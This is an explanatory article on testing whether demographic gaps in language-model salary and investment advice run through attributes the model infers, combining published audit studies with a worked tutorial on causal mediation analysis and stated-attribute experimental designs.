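# Testing whether demographic gaps in AI advice run through inferred attributes

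## Gaps in advice and the two routes they can take

A demographic gap in AI advice is an average difference between the answers a language model gives to users who differ only in apparent sex, race, age or other group membership. People now ask language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, what salary to request, how to invest and whether to see a doctor. Researchers look for gaps by sending a model the same question many times and changing only the demographic cue, which is the part that signals the user's group. The cue may be a plain statement ("I am a woman"), a name, a dialect or an earlier conversation.

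A gap in advice is harder to explain than to find. A model may respond to the word "woman" itself or to something it infers from the word, such as a career break or a lower current income, and either can produce the same dollar figure. One way to tell the two apart is to state the inferred fact in the prompt, with the same value for everyone, and see how much of the gap remains.

### A salary audit from 2025

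In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 Plus for help with a pay negotiation. In each message, the user said they were applying for a junior or senior specialist post in one of five fields (business administration, engineering, law, medicine or social sciences) in Denver, Colorado, in 2024, and asked only for an opening salary figure. Within each comparison, the messages differed only in their first sentence, which gave the user's sex (male or female), ethnicity (Asian, Black, Hispanic or White) or migrant type (expatriate, migrant or refugee).

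Models choose their words partly at random, and the same prompt can produce different numbers on different runs, so the team ran every version 30 times on each model and compared the two sets of answers. Ten pairs of users, ten combinations of field and seniority, and four models make 400 comparisons, and 111 of them (27.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 20 significant differences.

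Most of those 111 involve ethnicity or migrant type, where expatriates tended to get higher figures and refugees mostly lower ones. Sex accounts for only 40 of the 400 comparisons, and the asterisks in the paper's charts mark 12 of the 40 as significant: five for Mixtral, four for Claude, two for Qwen and one for GPT-4o Mini. The gaps compounded when the team combined the highest-paid descriptions into a "Male Asian expatriate" and the lowest-paid into a "Female Hispanic refugee". The man got significantly higher figures in 35 of 40 comparisons.

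The same study also had the models answer exam questions in the character of a woman, a migrant and so on. Only 5 of 720 comparisons differed significantly, and two remained significant after correction for the number of tests. When the models instead graded a user's exam answer, every significant difference favoured women. The models accepted a woman's answer more often than a man's, sometimes when the answer was wrong. So a gap in salary advice does not reliably predict the size, or even the direction, of a gap in other tasks.

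Press coverage mostly relied on a single pair of answers. In The Next Web's *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (2025), ChatGPT's o3 model advises a woman to request $280,000 and a man $400,000. TechRadar's *Salary advice from AI low-balls women and minorities, says new report* repeated the figures. The Next Web credits the screenshots to Ivan Yamshchikov, who co-wrote the study, but the paper doesn't include o3 among its models, and the salary axes in its charts have no labels above $150,000. In the Birchtree post *Another good study with questionable reporting on LLMs*, the blogger objected that the pair was far from the typical result. He put the question to o3 once for each sex and got the higher number for the woman, though 30 runs would be better evidence than one.

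The Next Web also made a less obvious mistake when it wrote that the male and female profiles shared the same education and experience. The prompt mentioned neither. The applicants were identical only in that the model had equally little information about each, and it had to fill in the rest.

Newer models still show the salary gap. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent 80,000 queries to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, signalling sex through first names and pronouns while keeping qualifications, experience and occupation constant. All four models recommended higher salaries to men. The gap varied so much between models, from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude, that they advise against relying on the pooled average of $5,820.

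### Two routes to the same gap

These models may have responded to the word "woman" itself or to a guess that the word prompted. In the second case, the demographic cue changes an inferred attribute, which is a fact about the user that the prompt does not give and the model guesses. The inferred attribute then changes the advice.

cue → inferred attribute → advice

The other path skips the middle.

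cue → advice

Statisticians call the variable in the middle a mediator. Both paths can operate at once, and a simple comparison of answers to men and women measures their combined effect.

Suppose a model suggests a salary of $100,000 to a man and $94,000 to a woman, perhaps because it assumes she has spent some years out of work. A researcher adds to both prompts that the applicant has worked full time for ten years without a break. If the woman's figure rises to $99,000 and the man's does not change, most of the gap seems to have depended on the assumption about her career. If the figures remain $6,000 apart, that assumption did not cause the gap, but another could have, such as a guess about her current pay or her plans for children. The remaining gap is therefore "direct" only with respect to the attributes the researcher named. Epidemiologists have exact definitions for the effect along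 each path, and the choice of definition changes the result.

Born and colleagues offer the most suggestive evidence that gaps in advice come from an inferred attribute. They also asked the models to rank 25 terms that a candidate might negotiate. Remote or hybrid work and parental leave moved up most for women, with odds ratios of 2.32 and 2.26 (a ratio above 1 means the models gave the term higher priority for women). Stock options moved down most, at 0.61. The prompts contained nothing about family or caregiving. The team then asked 500 American adults to rate whether they associated each term with a breadwinner or a caregiver. These ratings correlated strongly with the models' male–female differences (rank correlation of 0.71 in absolute value).

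Either of two routes could produce this ranking. The models may have inferred that the women were likely caregivers and advised them accordingly, or they may have reproduced a link between "woman" and "parental leave" from their training text without inferring anything about the particular user. Born and colleagues write that the models infer users' preferences from the cue, but they also concede that their design cannot establish the mechanism.

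The guess can also be about someone other than the user. In the Birchtree post, o3 was allowed to explain its salary figure, and one reason it gave was that female physicians earn less than male ones, so a woman should open 5–10% above the local 75th percentile to compensate. Here the middle of the diagram is a belief about employers, and it raises the figure. This was one run, and a model can give a plausible reason regardless of how it arrived at the number. Still, it shows that an inferred route could narrow or reverse a gap, and that two routes with opposite effects could cancel out and leave no visible gap.

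### From paired testers to counterfactual prompts

Counterfactual prompting means changing one feature of a prompt, keeping the rest the same and comparing the answers. Audits of human decisions used the same idea long before language models, and *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2024) traces them back to the civil rights movement. In the classic version, researchers trained pairs of people, one White and one Black or Hispanic, to present themselves alike. They then sent both to apply for the same job and recorded who got further.

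*Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) describes several problems with studies that use matched pairs of testers. Two people matched on height, dialect, dress and interviewing style still differ in many other ways. The testers know the purpose of the study and may act on it, even unintentionally. They are also expensive, so studies use only a few pairs, and one badly matched pair can largely determine the result.

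Experiments with invented applicants avoid most of this. In 2001 and 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, usually four per advertisement. They randomly assigned each résumé a distinctively White or African American name. Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with African American names. A White name raised the callback rate about as much as eight additional years of experience.

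Bertrand and Mullainathan had already considered both routes. An employer might infer race from a name such as Latoya or Tyrone, or might infer a poor family, so an employer who cared only about social background could still produce the gap. They tested this in two ways. They had assigned home addresses at random, and reasoned that if the names mainly signalled disadvantage, an address in a better neighbourhood should help Black applicants more than White ones. Better addresses raised callbacks in general but did not help Black applicants more. They also looked up how educated the mothers of children with each name tended to be. If employers were responding to social background, names from better-educated families should get more callbacks within each race and sex. The correlation was negative in all four groups, though none was statistically significant. Neither test is decisive, since an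 address reveals only so much about a childhood and there were few names per group. But the address test is an early version of stating an inferred attribute in a prompt, since both methods supply some of the information that might be inferred from the name and check whether the gap shrinks.

Research on language models adopted the design, sometimes almost unchanged. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, a 2026 audit of résumé screening, followed a 2022 field experiment by the economists Kline, Rose and Walters as closely as it could. It had models score 24,024 Black–White pairs of invented candidates for real job postings. In tests of advice, the swap can be even smaller. In *The Worth of a "Wo"*, Foltyn and Olsson changed only "man" to "woman" in requests to 33 models for investment advice, and found that the models told women to put 1.8 percentage points less into equity funds.

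This method suits a model better than an employer. Researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times, in separate conversations so that no answer affects the next, and they can add or remove a fact at will. But they cannot guarantee that the cue carries only the meaning they intended. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that a name rarely signals just one attribute. The 2004 study had the same problem and acknowledged that, strictly, it had measured the effect of how a name sounds.

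### Taste, statistics and missing facts

Economists distinguish two kinds of discrimination that resemble the two routes. In taste-based discrimination, which goes back to Gary Becker, an employer (or the employer's customers or staff) prefers not to deal with a group. In statistical discrimination, the employer uses group membership as a stand-in for something hard to observe, such as skill. The employer's beliefs about the group can be wrong, and *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* shows that a researcher who overlooks this can mistake a false belief for a taste.

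The inferred route is close to statistical discrimination, a term Born and colleagues use for applying group averages to people who have revealed nothing about their own preferences, whether or not the averages are accurate. The direct route only loosely resembles taste-based discrimination, because a learned association between "female" and smaller salary figures would be enough to produce a gap without any dislike. That association is also statistical, since it comes from patterns in the training data, even though the model doesn't guess anything about the individual before answering.

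Separating the two routes matters in practice because they call for different remedies. *Is Labour Market Discrimination against Ethnic Minorities Better Explained by Taste or Statistics?* (2020) makes the same point about hiring. If a gap comes from missing facts, it may close once the user supplies them, and a developer could train the model to ask about work history before naming a figure. Audits with very short prompts, like the Denver one, would then overstate the gap for people who describe themselves at length. A direct gap will remain however much detail the user gives, and only a change to the model or its instructions will remove it. The investment study suggests that both routes contribute, since the gap shrank but did not disappear when Foltyn and Olsson gave the models richer information about the investor.

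Advising users to supply the facts helps less than it sounds, however. Born and colleagues point out that a woman who asks for salary advice cannot see what an otherwise identical man was told, so she has no way of knowing that the model assumed something about her, or which fact would correct the assumption.

### Differences in what people write

A cue swap changes one word in an otherwise identical prompt, so it misses differences in advice that arise because women and men write different prompts. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) had a representative sample of people write their own requests for help with spending and investing, and passed them to GPT-5.2. The model recommended that women hold a smaller share of their money in equities than men. About two-thirds of the difference came from women and men writing different prompts, and one-third from gender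 labels on otherwise identical ones. In the team's simulations, according to MIT Sloan, such differences in investment advice left women with roughly $50,000, or 4%, less wealth at age 60.

Only that last third is a gap in the two-route diagram's sense. Stating an inferred attribute can help to explain it, but would not explain the larger part wherever women and men ask for different things. The two parts may also point in opposite directions. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) used people's real earlier conversations as the cue instead of a label, and the two models it tested recommended higher salaries to women than to men.

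## How epidemiology defines direct and indirect effects

Social scientists and epidemiologists use mediation analysis to divide an effect between two routes. A typical question is whether a talking therapy relieves depression by changing how patients think, or only because patients in therapy also take more antidepressants. In a test of AI advice, the demographic cue corresponds to the therapy, the inferred attribute to the antidepressants, and the advice to the level of depression.

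To illustrate the definitions, suppose a model infers whether a user has a higher or a low income and recommends what share of their savings to hold in equities. The table gives its average recommendation for each combination of demographic group and inferred income, and how often it infers a low income for each group. The figures are invented and produce a far larger gap than the one Foltyn and Olsson found.

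| Cue | Share in equities, higher income inferred | Share in equities, low income inferred | How often the model infers a low income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 80 | 60 | 20% |
| Woman | 76 | 50 | 50% |

Men receive an average recommendation of 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 60 = 76, and women 0.5 × 76 + 0.5 × 50 = 63, so the gap (women minus men) is −13 points. Both routes contribute, because the model gives women lower recommendations at either income and also infers a low income for women more often. The problem is how to divide the 13 points between the two routes.

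### The regression method and where it fails

The older solution uses regression, which estimates how much an outcome changes with one variable while the others stay the same. The social psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny popularised a version of it in 1986. The researcher checks that the cue predicts the advice and that the cue predicts the mediator, then regresses the advice on the cue and the mediator together. If the coefficient on the cue is smaller with the mediator included, the mediator seems to explain part of the gap.

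VanderWeele (2016), in *Mediation Analysis*, a guide for public health researchers, sets out two ways to turn the shrinkage into a number. Write A for the cue (0 for a man, 1 for a woman), M for the mediator (0 for a higher income, 1 for a low one) and Y for the advice. The regressions are:

Y = φ₀ + φ₁A

Y = θ₀ + θ₁A + θ₂M

M = β₀ + β₁A

Both methods take θ₁ as the direct effect. The difference method takes φ₁ − θ₁ as the indirect effect, and the product method takes β₁ × θ₂, which is the effect of the cue on the mediator times the effect of the mediator on the advice. In linear regressions like these, the two methods give the same indirect effect. With equal numbers of male and female prompts, the total effect in the example is −13, the direct effect is −5.9 and the indirect effect is −7.1.

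The difference between how the model treats men and women is 4 points when it infers a higher income and 10 when it infers a low one. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of the cue depends on the value of the mediator. The regression above estimates only one direct effect, so its figure of 5.9 points is a weighted average of 4 and 10. The weights depend on how many male and female prompts the researcher sends. With three male prompts for every female one, the estimated direct effect becomes −6.4, even though the model has not changed.

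A more serious failure occurs when something else affects both the mediator and the outcome. VanderWeele's example is a randomised trial of cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients who received the therapy had fewer depressive symptoms but also took more antidepressants. A regression of symptoms on both therapy and antidepressant use makes the drugs appear to increase depression. The researchers had randomised only the therapy, and the patients taking antidepressants were almost certainly in harder circumstances, such as a bereavement or a failing relationship.

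The same mistake can make a direct effect appear where there is none. Suppose that half the men and half the women in the equity example mention renting their home, and that the model recommends 60 to renters and 80 to everyone else, regardless of sex or income. Among men, it infers a low income for 40% of renters and none of the others. Among women, it infers a low income for 60% of renters and 40% of the others. Overall, it still infers a low income for 20% of men and 50% of women. The men in the low-income group are all renters, so their recommendations average 60. Two in five of the women in that group are not renters, so theirs average 68. A researcher who overlooked renting would conclude that the model favours women by 8 points among users with a low inferred income, although sex makes no difference to its advice. Assigning the cue at random does not prevent this error, because grouping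 users by inferred income afterwards undoes the balance in renting between men and women.

The difference method has a further problem with yes-or-no advice, such as whether to see a doctor. Researchers often analyse such answers with logistic regression, which reports odds ratios. Its coefficients tend to grow when any predictor of the outcome is added, even one unrelated to the cue. This growth can hide the drop in the cue's coefficient that the method uses to measure the indirect effect. VanderWeele notes that the method therefore tends to understate the indirect effect unless the outcome is rare (10% is a common cutoff), so an unchanged coefficient is not evidence that the mediator has no effect.

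### Definitions that do not depend on a regression

Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, and later Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, instead first defined the effects as comparisons between hypothetical situations, then asked whether data could reveal them.

The definitions use potential outcomes, which are the outcomes the same case would have under each condition. Here, each case is a prompt. Y(woman) is the advice the model would give if the prompt contained the cue "woman", and M(woman) is the income it would infer with that cue. Y(woman, low) is the advice it would give with the same cue if the inferred income were set to low. E is the average over all prompts.

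The total effect compares the advice under the two cues and lets the inferred income follow.

Total effect = E[Y(woman)] − E[Y(man)] = 63 − 76 = −13

The controlled direct effect compares the two cues with the mediator set to the same value, m, for everyone. The effect can differ from one value of m to another.

Controlled direct effect = E[Y(woman, m)] − E[Y(man, m)]

For a higher income, this is 76 − 80 = −4. For a low income, it is 50 − 60 = −10.

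The natural direct effect also changes only the cue, but each prompt keeps the income that the model would have inferred for a man.

Natural direct effect = E[Y(woman, M(man))] − E[Y(man, M(man))]

The first term is the average for users whom the model advises as women but whose incomes it infers as if they were men. The model infers a low income for 20% of them, so their average is 0.8 × 76 + 0.2 × 50 = 70.8, and the natural direct effect is 70.8 − 76 = −5.2. Pearl points out that this effect is an average of the controlled direct effects, weighted by the reference group's incomes: 0.8 × (−4) + 0.2 × (−10) = −5.2.

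The natural indirect effect is the change in advice when the cue stays at "woman" but the inferred income changes from what it would be for a man to what it would be for a woman.

Natural indirect effect = E[Y(woman, M(woman))] − E[Y(woman, M(man))] = 63 − 70.8 = −7.8

The natural direct and indirect effects add up to −13. Regression can reproduce them with an interaction term, θ₃AM. VanderWeele's formulas then become θ₁ + θ₃β₀ for the direct effect and β₁(θ₂ + θ₃) for the indirect effect. In the example, these are −4 − 6 × 0.2 = −5.2 and 0.3 × (−20 − 6) = −7.8.

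Pearl explains the difference between controlled and natural direct effects with the example of a patient whose drug gives her headaches. She takes aspirin only for those headaches, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect on her is zero, because it is measured with aspirin held at the level she would take without the drug, which is none. Its controlled direct effect is not zero if a doctor gives her aspirin whether or not she takes the drug. The controlled effect helps to predict what happens if everyone takes a set dose of aspirin, while the natural effect helps to predict what happens if the manufacturer removes the headaches and people otherwise behave as they did.

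The term "natural indirect effect" has two meanings, which can cause confusion when comparing papers. Pearl's original definition holds the cue at the reference value, here "man". It compares E[Y(man, M(woman))], which is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 60 = 70, with 76, giving an indirect effect of −6. Adding the direct effect of −5.2 gives −11.2, which leaves 1.8 points of the gap unexplained. Pearl's two effects sum to the total effect in linear models but not in general. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) mentions his version but holds the treatment at its new value, as VanderWeele does, so that the direct and indirect effects sum to the total.

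Robins and Greenland called −5.2 the pure direct effect and −7.8 the total indirect effect. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), Pearl preferred the term "natural" because these effects let the mediator vary as it normally would. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, present both this split of the total and a second one, which pairs Pearl's indirect effect of −6 with a direct effect of 63 − 70 = −7. The two splits differ in whether the 1.8 points count as direct or indirect, and neither is more correct. They would agree if the cue and the mediator did not interact.

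### Why the eliminated effect is not the indirect effect

The eliminated effect is the total effect minus the controlled direct effect, or how much of the gap goes away when the mediator takes the same value for everyone. It is −13 − (−4) = −9 if that value is a higher income, and −13 − (−10) = −3 if it is a low income. The part of the gap that runs through income is −7.8, so neither eliminated effect measures it.

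VanderWeele's four-way decomposition explains the discrepancy. It starts from the interaction, which is the male–female difference at a low income minus the difference at a higher one: (50 − 60) − (76 − 80) = −6. With the higher income as the reference value, the total effect has four parts.

| Part | Calculation | Points | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | 76 − 80 | −4 | Neither interaction nor mediation |
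| Reference interaction | −6 × 0.2 | −1.2 | Interaction only |
| Mediated interaction | −6 × (0.5 − 0.2) | −1.8 | Interaction and mediation |
| Pure indirect effect | (60 − 80) × (0.5 − 0.2) | −6 | Mediation only |

The natural direct effect is the sum of the top two rows, and the natural indirect effect is the sum of the bottom two. The eliminated effect is the sum of every row except the top one, so it includes the reference interaction.

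The reference interaction comes from the fifth of prompts for which the model would infer a low income even if the user were a man. The cue did not cause that inference, but the model treats women 10 points worse than men when it infers a low income, and only 4 points worse when it infers a higher one. Setting everyone's income to "higher" therefore narrows the gap by 6 points on these prompts, or 1.2 points overall. None of this reduction comes from the model inferring different incomes for women and men.

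Suppose the model inferred a low income for 20% of both men and women. The cue would then have no effect on inferred income, so the indirect effect would be zero. The total gap would be −5.2. Fixing everyone at a higher income would still shrink the gap to −4, and fixing everyone at a low income would widen it to −10. A researcher who took either change as a sign of mediation would be wrong.

The choice of reference value changes two of the four parts. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the formulas for any reference value. With a low income as the reference, the controlled direct effect is −10 and the reference interaction becomes +4.8, while the other two parts remain −1.8 and −6. The reference interaction is positive because the model would have inferred a higher income for 80% of men, and setting their income to "low" exposes them to the larger male–female difference.

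The share of the gap that income "explains" therefore varies widely with the definition, even for the same four recommendations. It is 69% if the researcher fixes a higher income and 23% with a low one. It is 60% by the natural indirect effect and 46% by Pearl's version of it.

The eliminated effect is still useful. VanderWeele considers controlled direct effects often more relevant to policy, because they describe what would remain after an intervention. A developer who wants to know how large the gap would be among users who all report a higher income needs the −4, not the −5.2.

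### What the data must satisfy

All of these effects are defined for any model, but calculating them from data requires assumptions. Some are basic. Both incomes must sometimes occur under both cues, and the advice that follows when the model happens to infer a low income must match the advice when something sets the inferred income to low. The rest concern confounding, meaning a common cause of two of the variables. VanderWeele lists four conditions, which need to hold once the researcher has adjusted for measured background variables:

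- Nothing else affects both the cue and the advice.
- Nothing else affects both the mediator and the advice.
- Nothing else affects both the cue and the mediator.
- Nothing that the cue itself changes affects both the mediator and the advice.

Estimating a controlled direct effect requires only two of the conditions, the one about cue and advice and the one about mediator and advice, while estimating natural effects requires all four. The last condition would fail if the word "woman" led the model to infer a career break, and that inference both lowered the income it inferred and made its advice more cautious. The inferred career break would then be a second mediator and would also confound the relationship between inferred income and advice. In general, the natural effects through income would then be impossible to calculate, even with perfect data on both mediators.

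If the conditions hold, the mediation formula supplies the missing average:

E[Y(woman, M(man))] = Σₘ E[Y | woman, m] × P(m | man)

This means taking the average advice to women at each inferred income and weighting it by how often the model infers that income for men, which gives the figure of 70.8. No run of the model produces Y(woman, M(man)), because no prompt has both the cue "woman" and the income inferred for a man. Statisticians call such a quantity cross-world because it combines the outcome under one condition with the mediator from another.

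The formula works only if the prompts that would lead the model to infer a low income for a man are typical in how it would answer them for a woman. In symbols, Y(woman, m) must be independent of M(man). Suppose that half the prompts mention a young child. For men, the mention affects only the inferred income, which is low in 40% of prompts with a child and never otherwise. For women, it affects only the advice given when the inferred income is low, which is 30 with a child and 70 without. Every number in the original table stays the same, but the true value of E[Y(woman, M(man))] is now 66.8, so the natural direct effect is −9.2 and the natural indirect effect is −3.8. A researcher who compared prompts with and without a child would discover this, but could never be sure of having checked every feature of the prompts that matters.

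*Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) describes a medical case with the same structure. It imagines a gene that slows people's walking only if they have not had a knee replacement, and worsens scarring only if they have. Within either group, the gene does not confound the relationship between walking speed and quality of life, and all the ordinary checks succeed, but the estimated natural effects are still wrong.

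Whether this should worry researchers depends partly on which theory of causation they accept. Pearl represents each variable as a function of its causes and an independent error term, and in that framework the cross-world condition follows once the four conditions above hold. James Robins's framework makes assumptions only about what happens within one condition at a time, so researchers who use it have to defend the cross-world condition separately. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) gives the main objection, that even an experiment could not verify the cross-world condition. In *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality*, Imai, Keele and colleagues (2011) make the related point to political scientists that randomising both the treatment and the mediator is not enough to identify a mechanism.

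Without the cross-world condition, the data usually give only a range for the natural direct effect. Andrews and Didelez provide a formula for this range when every variable has two values. Suppose the model answers yes or no to whether the user should hold most of their savings in equities, and the figures in the table are now percentages of yes answers. The natural direct effect could then lie anywhere from −20 to +20 percentage points. Nabi and Benkeser note that such bounds are sometimes wider than necessary. Still, most of the precision in "−5.2" comes from assuming the cross-world condition, which nobody can check.

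Other researchers have replaced the natural effects with ones that avoid the problem. Interventional effects give each case a mediator value drawn at random from the other group's distribution, instead of the value that case would have had. This changes the question from how much of the gap passed through income to what would happen if one group's inferred incomes were distributed like the other's. Nabi and Benkeser doubt that doctors would ever carry out such a random scheme. With prompts it would be easy, because a researcher who knew the percentages could write a higher income into 80% of the female prompts and a low income into the other 20%. Separable effects instead split the cause into two components, one acting only through the mediator and one only outside it. That can be realistic for a vaccine, where different ingredients may produce the immunity and the side effects, but it is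 harder to imagine for the word "woman".

### What carries over to a language model

Two difficulties that dominate the medical literature mostly disappear when the subject is an AI model. The researcher chooses the cue, so nothing can confound its effect on the inferred attribute or the advice. The researcher can also run the same prompt under both cues. Robins and Greenland concluded that checking the cross-world condition would take what Andrews and Didelez call a "crossover trial without carryover effects", in which a person experiences one condition, returns exactly to their earlier state and then experiences the other. This is rarely possible with patients but easy with a model that starts each conversation afresh.

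The mediator remains hard to measure. In a drug trial, a nurse can record how much aspirin each patient takes, but a model's guess about income is hidden inside it and may never appear in the answer. Running a prompt with "man" and then with "woman" shows the advice in each case but not the model's guesses. The model may also make several guesses at once, about marital status, children or tolerance for risk, and these can influence one another. VanderWeele warns against estimating the effect through each mediator separately and adding up the results, because this fails if the mediators affect one another or interact. Treating the whole set as one joint mediator is safer, but it doesn't show which guess mattered.

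Stating the income in the prompt solves part of this problem. If the model treats a stated income like one it had inferred, a factorial design that tests every combination of cue and stated income would supply the four recommendations in the table. Those recommendations give the controlled direct effects of −4 and −10, and subtracting these from the original gap of −13 gives the eliminated effects of −9 and −3. Robins and Greenland found the same limit for disease, where even a trial that randomises both exposure and mediator cannot separate direct from indirect effects when the two interact. Such a trial can still estimate how much of the harm controlling the mediator would prevent.

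To get from there to −5.2 and −7.8, a researcher would also need to measure how often the model infers a low income, which in this example is for 20% of men and 50% of women. VanderWeele reports that randomly misclassifying a two-valued mediator, such as whether the model infers a low income, makes the indirect effect look too small and the direct effect too large when the cue and the mediator do not interact.

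## The case for stating the variable and measuring the gap that remains

When a prompt states the attribute a model would otherwise infer, the researcher no longer needs to find out what the model guessed, which is the hardest part of mediation analysis. The political scientists Avidit Acharya, Matthew Blackwell and Maya Sen made the case for this approach in the journal Political Analysis in 2018. They were writing about surveys of people, but most of their reasoning also applies to prompts.

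### A design from survey research

Acharya, Blackwell and Sen's main example is a survey about US Supreme Court nominees. Respondents may support a nominee more or less when the profile says the nominee is Black instead of White. Racial attitudes could explain the difference, but so could an assumption that the Black nominee is a Democrat, or that the White nominee has more experience as a judge. The researchers therefore randomise both the nominee's race and whether the profile mentions a party. Some respondents see no party, and others see "Republican" or "Democrat".

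The same design applied to the invented equity example gives six averages. The left column shows the model's average recommendations when it has to infer the user's income, and the other two columns show its averages when the prompt states the income. The figures assume the model treats a stated income like an inferred one.

| | Income unstated | Higher income stated | Low income stated |
|---|---|---|---|
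| Man | 76 | 80 | 60 |
| Woman | 63 | 76 | 50 |
| Gap (woman minus man) | −13 | −4 | −10 |
| Eliminated effect | | −9 | −3 |

Acharya, Blackwell and Sen define three quantities from such a table. The controlled direct effect is −4 or −10 here. The natural-mediator effect is the change in one group's average when the researcher leaves the income out instead of stating it. Leaving the income out, rather than stating a higher one, lowers the average recommendation by 13 points for women (63 − 76) and 4 points for men (76 − 80). The eliminated effect is the change for women minus the change for men, −13 − (−4) = −9, which also equals the original gap minus the controlled direct effect.

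The natural-mediator effect gets less attention than the other two but is useful for advice. In this example, a well-paid woman who doesn't mention her income loses more than three times as much as a well-paid man who doesn't mention his.

Random assignment is enough to estimate all six averages, and so all three quantities. The researcher sets the stated income, so no hidden characteristic of the user or the prompt can influence it. Using the −4 to explain the −13 also requires assuming that a fact has the same effect on the answer whether the respondent inferred it or read it. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen call this the manipulation exclusion restriction. A survey would violate it if mentioning a party made respondents think the study was about partisanship and give party more weight than usual. If the assumption fails, −4 is still the correct gap among users who state a higher income, but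 it is weak evidence about why the gap is −13 among users who state nothing.

### Why not simply ask?

The usual alternative is to ask respondents what they inferred and put the answers into a mediation analysis. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen object that this part of the experiment is observational, because nobody randomised the inferences. In their example, a survey about pre-emptive military strikes, anxious respondents might both see a foreign country as more threatening and be more willing to attack it.

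Stating the attribute avoids this problem, but the result cannot separate the indirect effect from the interaction between cue and attribute. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen accept this because they think an explanation of an effect should cover both the process that produces it and the circumstances that strengthen or weaken it. They therefore count both parts of the eliminated effect as part of the mechanism. This definition is reasonable for learning which facts would change the gap, but it doesn't help determine whether the model guesses different incomes for women and men, since the eliminated effect can be large even when the guesses are identical.

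Choosing the stated value carefully reduces the problem, because the interaction part is zero if the model would have inferred that value for everyone in the reference group. In the equity example, this is a reason to state a higher income, which the model already infers for most men.

### The Supreme Court experiment

The data came from an experiment that Sen ran in December 2013 and reported in *How Political Signals Affect Public Support for Judicial Nominations* (2017). Sen showed 1,650 American adults six invented nominees each, with randomly chosen age, gender, race, religion, law school, work experience and clerkship history. The profiles included the nominee's political leaning for 886 respondents and omitted it for the other 764. Among respondents who saw the political leaning, a nominee who shared their party was about 10 percentage points more likely to receive strong support.

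Acharya, Blackwell and Sen reanalysed the answers of the 583 Democrats. When the profile omitted party, these respondents favoured Black nominees over White ones. The eliminated effect was positive whether the stated party was Republican or Democrat, and the team concluded that inferred party could explain most of the effect of race. Sen had described respondents as using race to "fill in the gaps" when party was missing. The evidence is not overwhelming, since her summary of how effects changed when party was withheld used a lenient 10% significance threshold. Still, the team could trace an apparent preference for Black nominees largely to a preference for probable Democrats without asking respondents what they had assumed.

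### What it takes to recover an indirect effect

Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013) had already analysed a closely related arrangement, which they call the parallel design, in *Experimental Designs for Identifying Causal Mechanisms*. Researchers randomly split the sample between two experiments, one that randomises only the treatment and one that randomises both the treatment and the mediator. Imai and his colleagues write that the importance of their "consistency" assumption, which plays the same role as the manipulation exclusion restriction, "cannot be overstated".

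To estimate an indirect effect, Imai and colleagues also assume that the treatment and the mediator do not interact. In an audit, this means that changing the income from higher to low would alter the advice by the same amount for a woman as for a man. All the controlled direct effects would then be equal, and subtracting their common value from the total effect would give the indirect effect. The equity example violates this assumption, because a low income reduces the equity recommendation by 20 points for men and 26 for women. Imai and colleagues' formula averages the controlled direct effects over the stated incomes, so it would give an indirect effect of −6 if half the prompts stated a low income and −7.5 if a quarter did. The result would therefore depend on the researcher's choice of prompts and would not be a property of the model.

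The formula can fail even when the interaction is zero on average. Imai and colleagues construct such a population, in which the formula gives an indirect effect of 0 when the true value is 1, the largest possible. To apply their example to advice, suppose the model answers yes or no to whether the user should buy shares. In half the prompts, it infers a low income for women and a higher one for men, and says yes only to low-income women and higher-income men. In the other half, it infers a higher income for women and a low one for men, and says yes only to higher-income women and low-income men. Every user gets a yes, so there is no gap. With income stated, all four combinations of cue and income get a yes half the time, so income appears irrelevant. Yet if a prompt kept the cue "woman" and the model inferred the income it would have inferred for a man, the answer would change to no in every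 case.

The example is artificial, but it shows why researchers who survey people cannot verify the assumption, because each person gives only one of the four answers needed to check it. An auditor studying a model can run each prompt in all four versions and check whether the interaction is close to zero for that prompt. Even then, interactions in individual runs could cancel out when averaged over many runs of the same prompt.

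Without the no-interaction assumption, the parallel design gives only a range for the indirect effect. When the mediator and outcome each have two values, randomising the treatment alone always leaves a range that includes zero, but the parallel design can sometimes narrow it enough to show whether the indirect effect is positive or negative. In *Identification of Causal Mechanisms Based on Between-Subject Double Randomization Designs*, Wunsch and Strobl combine two experiments in a similar way, but instead assume that any unobserved confounders do not change how strongly the mediator affects the outcome. Their main experiment also measures the mediator, so an auditor who has only the model's advice cannot use their method.

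### Building the audit

The design needs little adaptation for language models. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding*, a 2022 statistics paper, points out that audit studies change the information a decision-maker receives, not the person described. Stating an income is another change to that information. In one of the paper's examples, Shapiro and colleagues (2018) showed neonatologists a description of a woman in imminent labour and randomised both her race and her socioeconomic status.

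An audit starts with a list of attributes that the model might infer from the cue and that could affect the advice. For salary advice, these might include current pay, years of experience, career breaks and caring responsibilities. The model's explanations and advice can suggest others. For example, Born and colleagues found that parental leave moved up the list of negotiating priorities for women. The researcher should fix the list and the main comparison before collecting data, because testing many attributes at the 5% level will produce some false positives.

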